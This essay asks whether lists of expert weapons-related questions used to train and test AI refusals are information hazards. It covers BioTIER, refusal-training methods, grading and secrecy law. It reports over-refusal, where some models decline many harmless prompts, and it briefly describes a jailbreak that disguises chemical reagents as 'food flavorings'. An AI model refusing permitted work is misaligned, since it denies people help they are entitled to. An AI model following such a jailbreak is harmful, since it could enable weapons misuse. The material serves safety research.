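# Whether lists of expert weapons-related questions are information hazards

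## What is a refusal prompt set, and what is an information hazard?

A refusal prompt set is a collection of requests that an AI model should decline, often mixed with similar requests that it should answer. Companies that build chatbots use these sets to train their models to refuse requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and later to test whether the training worked. The most realistic requests come from specialists, who know what somebody building a weapon would need to ask. Many of these specialists keep their lists private, even when the lists contain no answers, because they assume that a question can be dangerous by itself. In other words, they treat the questions as an information hazard, which is a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information.

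### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text. Some of that text concerns pathogens and poisons, so the model can often answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually teach a model to refuse. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on a chosen set of examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits the reply in such examples into a stock refusal sentence and an explanation of the reason. Neither part contains what the request asked for, so anything sensitive in this kind of refusal data is in the request.

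Many companies add a second barrier outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, classes refusal training as a model-level safeguard. It classes classifiers, which are separate programs that read requests and replies and block the dangerous ones, as system-level safeguards. The user gets no answer in either case, but the two can perform very differently. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested several variants of an OpenAI model on one set of hazardous tasks for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused 2.1% of the requests. The variants with full safeguards refused all of them, because the classifiers blocked them. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused every request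 with the classifiers still off.

Refusal training also causes over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate requests. According to Xue and colleagues, the model learns to associate refusal with certain cues in the harmful training requests, and some of those cues are innocent. Kim and Kim give the example of someone asking where to "shoot a good photo". A prompt set of only harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, so careful authors include harmless ones too.

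### Training sets and benchmarks

Researchers use a training set to change a model and a benchmark to measure it. The benchmark needs requests that were not in the training set, because otherwise a good score may show only that the model has absorbed those particular items. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use web tools, followed this standard arrangement. Its training set paired 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with eight short refusals in rotation, so that each refusal served ten requests. The set also included 80 harmless instructions with ordinary helpful replies. The test used 296 different requests.

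The same request can be used as a training item or a test item. A developer who obtains a benchmark can train on it, which makes it much less useful as a test. People who write benchmarks in mathematics or law have the same worry. A list may therefore be kept private to preserve its value as a test, so its privacy doesn't prove that its authors consider the questions dangerous.

### BioTIER

Much of what follows uses *BioTIER* (Biological Targeted Information for Exclusion and Refusal) as an example. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues released this benchmark in July 2026. Fifteen specialists with doctorates in virology, microbiology, biosecurity or related fields wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and be approved by consensus. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, and the specialists wrote more prompts to fill them.

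The prompts fall into three risk sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on the narrowest and most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining high-risk pathogens. Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse these for practically everyone, with an exception for vetted researchers who test safeguards.
- Biomedical DURC has 149 prompts. The initials stand for "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research with notable potential for misuse. Here a model should refuse the general public and answer verified scientists.
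- Related Biology has 144 prompts that a model should always answer. They cover 24 themes with six prompts each. Ten of those themes lie deliberately close to the boundary: they concern alarming subjects, but at the level of a textbook or a policy seminar.

The first two sets make up the 398 prompts of BioTIER-refuse, and the third makes up BioTIER-permit. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the goal as a "Goldilocks" balance. A refusal score alone wouldn't measure this balance, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on BioTIER-refuse. Among the 52 models in the original study, refusal rates on BioTIER-refuse ranged from under 6% to over 96%. The model with the highest rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. A model's balance can change quickly.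 According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of the hazardous ones barely changed.

BioTIER's scoring is deliberately cruder than its sorting. Each model receives each prompt ten times. Unless a filter blocks the reply, three other language models vote on whether it contains the substantive content the prompt requested. They do not judge correctness, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a right one. BioTIER therefore measures how readily models answer, but gives little indication of how much their answers would help a malicious user.

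### The layers of a question dataset

Publishing a dataset like BioTIER involves about six decisions, because the dataset consists of layers that its owners can release separately.

| Layer | What it contains | In BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | The subjects, from broad sets down to themes and finer categories | Three sets and 53 themes, with public descriptions |
| Counts | The number of prompts in each theme | Public; from 5 to 32 |
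| Prompt text | The questions themselves | A few samples public, the rest available only on request |
| Metadata | Labels on each prompt, such as the type of organism and the presumed skill of the asker | Field names and some totals public |
| Model results | How often each model refuses or answers | Public, with some theme names in code |
| Reference answers | Correct answers for grading | None |

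The last row separates refusal benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks. Grading a knowledge benchmark such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with human virologists, requires a stored answer key, whereas grading refusals does not. This could change, because Marshall and colleagues plan to score the accuracy and usefulness of models' replies to hazardous prompts, which would probably require an answer key or something close to one.

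A prompt set's metadata can matter. BioTIER marks the presumed skill of the person asking as low, medium or high, and its team also rated prompts for detail and practicality. With those labels, a reader could sort the questions by difficulty or separate the practical ones from the conceptual ones, which a beginner could not do from the text alone.

Two harmless layers can also become sensitive when combined. Marshall and colleagues found one hazardous theme that nearly every model answered. They published the full list of themes, but when they reported this finding they replaced the theme's name with a code. Naming the theme would have pointed readers to a widespread gap in the safeguards. Anyone judging whether a "list" is dangerous has to specify which layers it includes.

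### What counts as an information hazard

The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". He excluded false information, although it can also cause harm, and did not weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits. Calling something an information hazard in his sense means that a risk exists, not that nobody should publish it. Everyday usage is looser. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase to "information that may be harmful to share", so it refers to the information itself rather than the risk.

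A question is neither true nor false, so it doesn't fit the definition neatly, but it can still convey true information. Its premises may state facts, and readers can infer from its place on an expert's list that an expert thought the matter important. Bostrom sorted information hazards by how information passes from one person to another, and five of his six types are useful here. They can be illustrated with the example of a house and a burglar.

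A *data hazard* lies in specific detail, such as the code for the burglar alarm. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that can enable harm without such detail. For example, a competent burglar may need only the idea that people who post holiday photographs are away from home, since he can work out the rest himself. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to try it.

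An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points to facts that are already known. For example, anyone walking down the street can see that the garden sheds have flimsy locks, but a residents' newsletter with the headline "Our sheds are the weak spot" still helps a thief who has been trying front doors. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anything that narrows the search helps. He concludes that information can be hazardous to repeat even when it is already public.

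A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can copy. If a retired burglar writes a memoir about how he planned a burglary, readers can imitate his method even if every address in the book is out of date. A *signalling hazard* comes from what an act reveals about the person who performs it. An owner who puts three padlocks on a shed shows his neighbours that he keeps something valuable inside. Secrecy can backfire in a similar way. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is worth having.

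### Information hazards in biology

Biosecurity used to concentrate on materials, such as stored virus samples. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that information is increasingly the greater concern, and that the usual debate between openness and secrecy is a poor way to deal with it. Most biological knowledge is dual-use to some degree, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so it can't be divided into a safe part and a dangerous part. Even knowing how a common medicine works could help someone make a pathogen resistant to it.

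They also argue that how dangerous a fact is depends partly on who might use it. Publishing an easily discovered fact adds little risk if the likely adversaries are few and highly capable, because they already know it or soon will. But if the likely adversaries are many and unskilled, most of them might never have worked it out alone. This is a reason for caution even about facts that any specialist would find obvious.

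Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing and seldom write down, rather than an experimental result. A piece poses a high risk only if it also adds substantially to what is already widely available.

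### The dispute over question lists

People who disagree about whether question lists are hazardous mostly disagree about what an attacker lacks. The lists may help an attacker a lot if he does not know what to ask, but they give him little if he lacks only the answers.

Those who see little danger in the lists argue that a question shows what someone wants to know without supplying the answer. BioTIER stores no answers, and its subjects already appear in its public taxonomy, official lists of regulated organisms and the scientific literature. Even a correct answer would leave a beginner far from a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. By the puzzle test, a piece of information carries little hazard when most of the related pieces are missing. An expert could have written the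 question and a beginner cannot use it, so it is hard to say whom secrecy stops. Secrecy does hinder small developers and outside researchers who want realistic requests for training and checking their own models.

Their opponents argue that such a list could shorten an attacker's search. A would-be attacker with little training does not know which of the many routes are promising or which step usually fails. Fifteen specialists have worked on something close to that problem, argued over the results in three rounds of review and sorted them by severity. Bostrom made the general point that the more defenders concentrate on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. The questions can also contain information themselves. Some BioTIER prompts include several paragraphs of background, and a premise can reveal a fact or the outline of a method. A well-made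 question gives a beginner the vocabulary he needs to search the literature or consult a chatbot. The fact that an expert could have written the question does not remove this worry, which concerns the much larger number of people who could not.

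## Can a model learn to refuse from questions alone?

A developer can teach a model to refuse using a specialist's list of dangerous questions, even if the list contains no answers. Anyone who thinks refusal data is harmless will probably start from this fact. The simplest training method needs no harmful answers at all. Other methods do use harmful text, but a model usually generates it inside the laboratory, and nobody has to publish it.

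### Fine-tuning on refusals

Suppose a library wants its chatbot to keep the endings of detective novels secret. The librarians write a question the chatbot should decline, such as "Who pushed Lady Ashworth off the pier?", and pair it with the reply "Sorry, I don't give away endings." That pair is one row of refusal data. It doesn't name the murderer, and the person writing it doesn't need to know who the murderer is.

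A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to lower a number called the loss. For the librarians' row, the loss is:

loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

Here p(refusal | prompt) is the probability that the model answers that prompt with that refusal. If the probability is 2% before training, the loss is 3.9. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1. The calculation doesn't include the murderer's name. The model still becomes less likely to reveal it because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 100%, so raising the refusal's probability lowers the total probability of the other replies.

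*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes out the same loss token by token, averaged over ordinary instructions paired with helpful replies and toxic prompts paired with refusals. The refusals can be a small minority. The paper cites experiments from 2023 in which a share of about 5% was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. The model reads the prompt during this training but does not learn to write it. For example, *PsychoSafe* (2026), which taught a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way, applied the loss only to the text the model was supposed to produce.

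The refusals can be generic. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) drew every refusal at random from 20 stock sentences and mixed in two harmless requests for each harmful one. Commercial developers word refusals more carefully, but they don't need harmful answers at this stage either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes taking unsafe prompts from four existing collections. The developers added instructions to the prompts to steer a model towards a suitable refusal, then used a classifier to filter out unsafe replies. For prompts about self-harm, the instructions encouraged the model to mention suicide helplines.

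A small set of prompts can also be expanded automatically into a much larger one. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started with 2,500 harmful English prompts from an existing collection. They replaced the dangerous phrases with placeholders, translated the resulting templates and filled the gaps again, sometimes with local names and organisations. This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages, including harmless counterparts. They used placeholders partly because a model well trained to refuse often declines even to translate a harmful prompt. When safety experts checked a sample, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. The original prompts were also general, so the result doesn't establish that the same method would preserve the technical meaning of a virologist's question.

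### Preference training and the rejected answer

Preference training uses two replies to the same prompt and teaches the model to favour one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used version, known as DPO. The librarians could use DPO too, but they would need an extra piece of text.

| | Fine-tuning row | DPO row |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Who pushed Lady Ashworth off the pier? | Who pushed Lady Ashworth off the pier? |
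| Preferred reply | Sorry, I don't give away endings. | Sorry, I don't give away endings. |
| Rejected reply | None | It was her gardener, Mr Pell. |

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began. For any reply, let r be the ratio of the two models' probabilities, with p for the model in training and p₀ for the frozen copy:

r(reply) = p(reply | prompt) / p₀(reply | prompt)

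The loss for one row is then:

loss = −log σ( β log r(preferred reply) − β log r(**rejected reply**) )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times more probable and the spoiler ten times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.49. Calculating the second ratio requires the text of the rejected reply, so the dataset has to contain the spoiler.

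*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) took harmful prompts for both fine-tuning and DPO from an Arabic translation of BeaverTails, an existing dataset that also contains harmful replies. For fine-tuning, the researchers paired the prompts with refusals. For DPO, they built 10,000 pairs with a refusal as the preferred reply and the harmful BeaverTails reply as the rejected one. They also added 10,000 pairs for harmless prompts. In one version, these pairs used a refusal as the rejected reply to discourage over-refusal, so half of the DPO data needed no harmful text.

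The person who writes the question doesn't have to write the harmful reply. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the model generates the replies and people mark which they prefer. The formula also doesn't require the rejected reply to be correct. Training on a row with "It was the butler" as the rejected reply would probably also discourage the chatbot from naming murderers, but it is less clear how well wrong answers would work in a technical subject like virology.

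Recent evidence on whether harmful replies are worth collecting is mixed. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports on models trained to refuse in Hausa. After fine-tuning alone, one model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The paper attributes the improvement to DPO's direct comparison between refusing and complying. However, the refusals were in poor Hausa, because DPO rewards a reply for being better than the alternative, even if it is badly written.

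*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Brazilian Portuguese model with DPO, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. One attempt looked nearly perfect by the usual training measures, yet the model refused none of 16 harmful requests unseen in training. Training on harmful replies therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn to refuse, even when the method uses those replies as intended.

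Better harmless prompts may partly substitute for harmful replies. Xue and colleagues wrote harmless requests around innocent cues that had become associated with refusal. Training on 248 of these requests gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than training on about 22,000 general-purpose instructions. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with DPO on the same set of weapons-related prompts, so it is hard to say how much a developer would lose by using no harmful replies.

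### Grading the model's own replies

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a prompt, the model generates replies, and a grader gives each one a score called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The dataset contains only prompts, but a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse may answer some of them, leaving harmful text on the developer's computers.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards produce such text deliberately. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with about 6,700 conversations, some of which ended in a request for unsafe content. They broke the company's written policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was:

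total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature of the reply, usually one of those probabilities, and each w is its weight. To find good weights, the researchers needed examples of good and bad behaviour. For a prompt that the model should refuse outright, they generated one ideal refusal, two clumsy refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. A model trained only to be helpful wrote the forbidden reply. That reply helped to set the weights, but only the ideal replies were used for fine-tuning.

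The method produced a model that was slightly less safe than one trained on human-labelled safety data but refused far fewer legitimate requests. Human evaluators found that it avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the other model, and answered 97.0% of legitimate requests, compared with 84.7%. The experiments covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so they did not directly test expert questions about weapons.

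Later methods rely more on the written policy. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the developers give a model each prompt with the relevant policy and record its reasoning and reply. A grader with access to the policy filters these examples. The developers then remove the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they use the same grader for reinforcement learning. No human has to write or label a reply. The filter is necessary because the model that generates the examples sometimes gets them wrong. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) counted harmful replies from several such "teacher" models and found fewer from the larger ones.

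GPT-5's training also rewards safe replies other than refusals. The method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and from 0 to 1 for safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A complete answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that leaves out the dangerous details but offers useful general information might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors the most helpful reply that the policy allows. In a controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, a model trained this way was as safe as one trained to refuse, and its safe replies scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness.

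The person who writes the prompts doesn't supply any answers. However, the grader needs to recognise when a reply goes too far, and a policy detailed enough to explain this for virology could itself be sensitive.

### Classifiers and changes inside the model

A classifier that reads only requests can be trained without harmful replies, because it only has to decide whether to block or allow each request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an example. Its developers first wrote a "constitution" listing behaviour to block and legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism or historical discussion. They then generated training examples on both sides of each boundary between the two.

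A classifier that reads a chatbot's replies has to learn what a harmful reply looks like. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes using the company's model, Claude, to write many synthetic prompts and replies in both allowed and forbidden categories. Anthropic gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The developers then translated the prompts and replies into other languages and rewrote some in the style of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering.

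In the successor system, a single classifier reads the request and the reply together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains the change with a jailbreak in which "food flavorings" is code for chemical reagents. The reply looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request that set up the code. Human testers' attacks succeeded less than half as often against the new classifier as before. A set of prompts with no replies would be only half of the training data for this kind of safeguard.

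Some methods change a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it processes text. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced one that aims to interrupt a harmful reply while the model is producing it. Training is meant to change the representations for a set of harmful material and preserve them for a "retain set". The researchers could also use the same two sets to train a probe, a small detector that stops the reply when it finds the harmful patterns.

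Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to decline, and it usually needs text that contains the knowledge. For the most dangerous subjects, Marshall and colleagues recommend the more drastic measure of leaving them out of the text a model first learns from. This has the same problem, because somebody has to find the hazardous documents before removing them. A list of questions would help to describe those documents but couldn't replace them.

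### Testing without reference answers

It is easier to test for refusal without hazardous answers than to train for it without them. The original BioTIER study involved 281,840 replies, far too many for specialists to read, so three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) graded whatever the companies' filters had let through. If a reply was empty but the model's reasoning was recoverable, they graded the reasoning. If both were empty, the result counted as a refusal.

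A partial answer counts as an answer, even if it is surrounded by warnings, and so does a complete answer with warnings. General or related information counts as a refusal if it leaves out what was asked for. Under these rules, the library's chatbot would fail the test if it named the butler as the culprit, even though the gardener did it. The graders wouldn't need to know the correct answer.

The three graders reached consensus in about 96% of the cases they judged, which Marshall and colleagues describe as similar to what they found when comparing human and model scoring. This is good evidence that the question "did the model answer?" is clear enough for automatic grading. But all three graders can make the same mistake, and the BioTIER team treats its results only as an upper bound on access to information.

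Some tests require more than a refusal but less than a full answer. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed biological hazard. In the first format, the agent received the task, and the researchers recorded whether it refused. In the second, the agent had to decide whether somebody *should* accept the task and choose reasons from a fixed list. For a hazardous task, the agent passed if it chose refusal and at least one of its reasons matched those of a human reviewer. The expert reviewers therefore had to label the type of danger, but they didn't have to explain how to carry out the task.

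Judging how much a reply would help an attacker takes more knowledge. Experts can write reference answers or read the replies themselves, or evaluators can rely on a capable model. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model rate unsafe replies by the severity and likelihood of the harm they could cause. On the biological prompts, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model. The researchers also checked their automatic grading against human judgement, but the reviewers were people with a strong record in general knowledge work, and the prompts covered illicit behaviour as a whole. Checking the grader's accuracy on biology in particular would still require biologists who know the answers.

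### How far the argument goes

The argument that a model can learn to refuse from questions alone is mostly sound for someone writing a question list. A developer can fine-tune on the questions with stock refusals or use them as prompts for reinforcement learning. When a method calls for harmful replies, the developer can usually get them from a model without safety training. If no available model can produce a dangerous answer to a question, there is less to suppress. Expert answers are hardest to replace in tests of accuracy and danger, but the developer can keep them separate from the questions.

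The argument is less accurate about what a laboratory holds. Several of the best-documented methods leave harmful replies on the developer's computers, as rejected answers, classifier examples or by-products of training. Those replies need protection even if the original list contained only questions.

This also doesn't mean the prompts are safe to publish. The fine-tuning loss has no term for a harmful answer, but it depends on the prompt, so the dataset has to include the prompt's full text. A prompt can contain more than a question. Most of the tasks from Wintermute and colleagues come with data files, and in the hazardous tasks the danger is hidden in those files, which the model receives as part of the prompt. Even the librarians' row, which never mentions the gardener, reveals that somebody pushes Lady Ashworth off the pier.

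## What can a question reveal without its answer?

The librarians' question reveals that somebody pushes Lady Ashworth, since it would otherwise have no true answer. Philosophers call such a fact a presupposition. A list of questions can also convey information through its author's choice of subjects, the number of questions on each and the order of the questions.

### Facts inside the question

Suppose a pastry chef asks, "Why does the glaze crack at step four when the kitchen is warm?" A reader who has never made the glaze learns that the recipe has at least four steps, the glaze can crack at the fourth, and a warm kitchen probably contributes. *Questions*, an entry by Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a definition from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a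 true answer only when the statement is true. The chef's question presupposes that the glaze cracks at step four, because if it never did, no explanation of why it cracks there could be true.

A presupposition can be false. Another chef might reply that the glaze cracks only when somebody forgets the butter, which Belnap and Steel would call a corrective answer. A novice can't correct the question, so he has to decide whether to trust the person who asked it. If a panel of specialists has approved the question, he has a good reason to.

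The wording determines how much a question gives away. "Why does the glaze crack?" reveals less than a question that also mentions the step and the warm kitchen. Developers of a refusal set could cut such details from their prompts, but that might make the test worse. Marshall and colleagues wanted to test whether models recognise danger from the meaning of a request or only from alarming words, so they varied BioTIER's prompts in length, tone and directness. The harmless prompts were generally shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so the detailed premises are probably concentrated in the hazardous prompts, where they matter most. However, some prompts obscure the type of organism to stop models relying on its name, which also gives a human reader less information.

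The questions to worry about are those that a reader could understand but not come up with. Many expert questions are useful only to experts, and a beginner might think of the simplest ones anyway. But people can usually understand more than they can invent. For example, a home baker who would never have connected cracks with room temperature would immediately understand a chef's question about the link. How many questions are worrying therefore depends on the reader.

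### The range of possible answers

A question can also narrow the range of answers that a reader considers. In 1973 the philosopher Charles Hamblin wrote that questions "set up a choice-situation between a set of propositions", meaning the possible answers. Suppose a fictional egg-peeling machine has jammed, and each of its 24 moving parts is equally likely to be the cause. A mechanic asks, "Is it the belt, the cam or the spring?" The natural reading presupposes that one of those three parts is to blame, so anyone who trusts the mechanic now has three parts to consider instead of 24. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, and getting from 24 to three takes three halvings, so the question conveyed three bits before anybody answered it.

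Many questions rule out nothing. In Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's 1984 theory, the complete answers to a question divide up all the possibilities, so that exactly one answer is true in any situation. If a mechanic asks "Is the spring longer than four centimetres?", the question eliminates neither yes nor no, but it does divide the possible lengths at four centimetres. Some later theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat a question as separating the differences people want to know about from those they don't care about. The mechanic apparently cares about the spring's length and not its colour, and something may change at around four centimetres. The reader has to guess this from the mechanic's likely motives, which is less reliable than deducing it, because the mechanic may have chosen four centimetres only because that was the length of the ruler.

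### What an expert chooses to ask

Suppose a master locksmith picks 40 exam questions from the thousand in a public textbook. Apprentices who see the list beforehand learn nothing new about locks, but they learn what the master thinks is important. If 20 questions are about springs and only two are about screws, they may also conclude that springs cause most of the trouble. A note that nine out of ten apprentices failed a certain question would point to a likely bottleneck, a step where attempts usually fail or stall.

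A refusal set offers weaker clues of this kind, because its prompts are chosen for a different reason. Marshall and colleagues wanted to cover everything from viruses to parasites, so a prompt may be in the set only because it filled a gap. Its inclusion shows that specialists thought a model should refuse it, but not that the method it asks about is the best route or would even work. The specialists still had to judge which subjects were dangerous enough for the Catastrophe Avoidance set, and a beginner couldn't easily reproduce that judgement.

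The number of prompts per theme is also ambiguous. A theme may have 32 prompts because it is difficult, because it is broad or because several authors happened to know a lot about it. BioTIER's harmless themes all have the same number of prompts, so those counts don't indicate difficulty. Authors worried about the counts in the hazardous sets could equalise those too, though they would lose some coverage.

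Difficulty ratings can reveal more, depending on what they rate. For BioTIER, language models scored each prompt on five-level scales for skill, detail, creativity and practicality. They repeated the scoring three times, and the team averaged the results and sorted them into low, medium and high. These scores describe the text of the prompt, which may not reflect how hard the step is. Someone can ask about an easy step in expert language, or ask a naive question about a step that experts fail at. A record of which questions specialists got wrong would be better evidence of a bottleneck, and a refusal benchmark doesn't need such a record.

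### How much a short list saves

In a simplified search, it is possible to calculate what an expert's selection is worth. Suppose an apprentice knows 200 ways to free a jammed lock. Exactly one will work, and he has no idea which. If he tries them in random order without repeating any, the right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. On average he will need:

(1 + 200) / 2 = 100.5 trials

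The master now gives him a list of eight methods that includes the right one. The average falls to:

(1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5 trials

The list has cut the possibilities from 200 to eight, a gain of log₂(200/8), or about 4.6 bits. The apprentice still doesn't know the answer, but he can expect to save 96 trials, which is about an hour and a half if each trial takes a minute and eight years if each takes a month.

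The master can take the gain away again by adding decoys. Suppose he pads the list with other methods from the textbook and shuffles it:

| List | Methods | Average trials | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 200 | 100.5 | 0 bits |
| The master's eight | 8 | 4.5 | 4.6 bits |
| With 24 textbook methods added | 32 | 16.5 | 2.6 bits |
| With 92 added | 100 | 50.5 | 1 bit |
| With all the other 192 added | 200 | 100.5 | 0 bits |

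He could also add methods that can't work, such as singing to the lock. If the apprentice can't recognise these, 192 of them would bring the average back to 100.5 trials, and any more would leave him worse off than having no list. But an apprentice who knows the original 200 methods can cross off everything else. Wrong questions have the same weakness. *Rejecting the Question* (Rosa, 2025) describes an attitude of treating a question as if none of its answers were true. An expert can reject a decoy in this way, while a novice may spend weeks looking for the answer. Wrong decoys therefore work best against novices, who are also most likely to benefit from the genuine questions.

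Decoy questions are awkward to use in a real refusal set. BioTIER includes harmless prompts, but anyone with its labels can separate them from the hazardous ones. Marking harmless questions for refusal too would hide the hazardous ones better, but training on those labels would teach a model to refuse textbook questions.

The calculation also assumes that the right method is definitely on the list. Let q be the probability that it is. If it isn't, the apprentice wastes eight trials and then needs an average of 96.5 more to search the remaining 192 methods. The overall average is:

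average trials = q × 4.5 + (1 − q) × 104.5

If q is 50%, the average is 54.5 trials, so even an unreliable list saves nearly half the trials. If q is 4%, the average is 100.5 and the list is worthless, because eight methods picked at random would do equally well. The objection about coverage is that q is low for a refusal set, because the specialists who wrote it weren't trying to pick the winning method. Their expertise probably puts q above chance, but it is hard to say by how much. The example also leaves out the difficulty of carrying out each trial, which may matter more than choosing it.

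### Order and the compilation effect

Authors often write questions from a threat model, an account of how an attacker might proceed. For example, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used threat models with successive stages to write questions about weapons-related knowledge. If a list keeps its questions in the order of the stages, readers can use it as an outline of the whole process. Authors can shuffle the questions, but a question's place in the process would still show if its theme were named after a stage or if it began "After removing the spring".

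A US court considered the importance of order in a dispute over lists of titles. Morton Halperin, a former official of the National Security Council, asked the council for the titles, but not the text, of the memoranda it used to study and record foreign policy decisions. The council drew up the lists for him and then classified them as secret, although many of the titles were unclassified. Officials argued that the lists would show foreign governments what worried the president and which documents were most worth stealing.

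In *Halperin v. National Security Council*, Judge Oberdorfer (1978) sided with the council. He thought a list in sequence would help foreign analysts even with the classified titles removed, but he left open a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Halperin had objected that foreign analysts would mislead themselves, because presidents made many decisions without writing these memoranda. The coverage objection to refusal sets is similar, because it holds that a reader may draw confident conclusions from a list that wasn't designed to support them. Oberdorfer didn't settle whether Halperin was right. He gave substantial weight to the officials' opinion and found it reasonable, so the case shows that the harm was plausible but not how large it was.

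The council was relying on the compilation effect, in which a collection reveals something that none of its items reveals alone. A bakery's individual invoices for flour, butter and rosewater reveal little, but a rival with a year's worth could estimate the proportions in the bakery's famous cake. In the US, section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. The order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so it wouldn't ordinarily apply to a private group's benchmark. Its test is still useful, because it requires somebody to identify what the collection adds.

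An appeals court had earlier considered what a collection might reveal that its individual items did not. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, wanted bulletins that listed the titles of military research reports, sometimes with summaries. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, Becker (1987) separated several possible problems. If the order of the reports was revealing, the department could delete the dates. If there were enough entries for a reader to guess the rest, it could release fewer. Becker was reluctant to say how many were too many and left that to the department. A reader might also draw conclusions from several reports on related topics, but that would depend on how much each entry contained.

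The experts disagreed about how many entries had summaries. The committee's expert said very few did, while the department's figures suggested that about 74% of 12,334 entries did. The court sent the case back to establish the facts, adding that the titles might be damaging even without summaries. One judge dissented because he thought the court had already accepted that the titles alone could reveal too much. For a question list, the equivalent dispute would be over how much background each prompt includes.

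Becker also noticed that a title's disappearance could be informative. A project that vanished from the bulletins had either ended or become too secret to list, so a foreign intelligence service could concentrate on the few that had vanished. Anyone who publishes successive versions of a question list could create the same problem by removing the most dangerous items.

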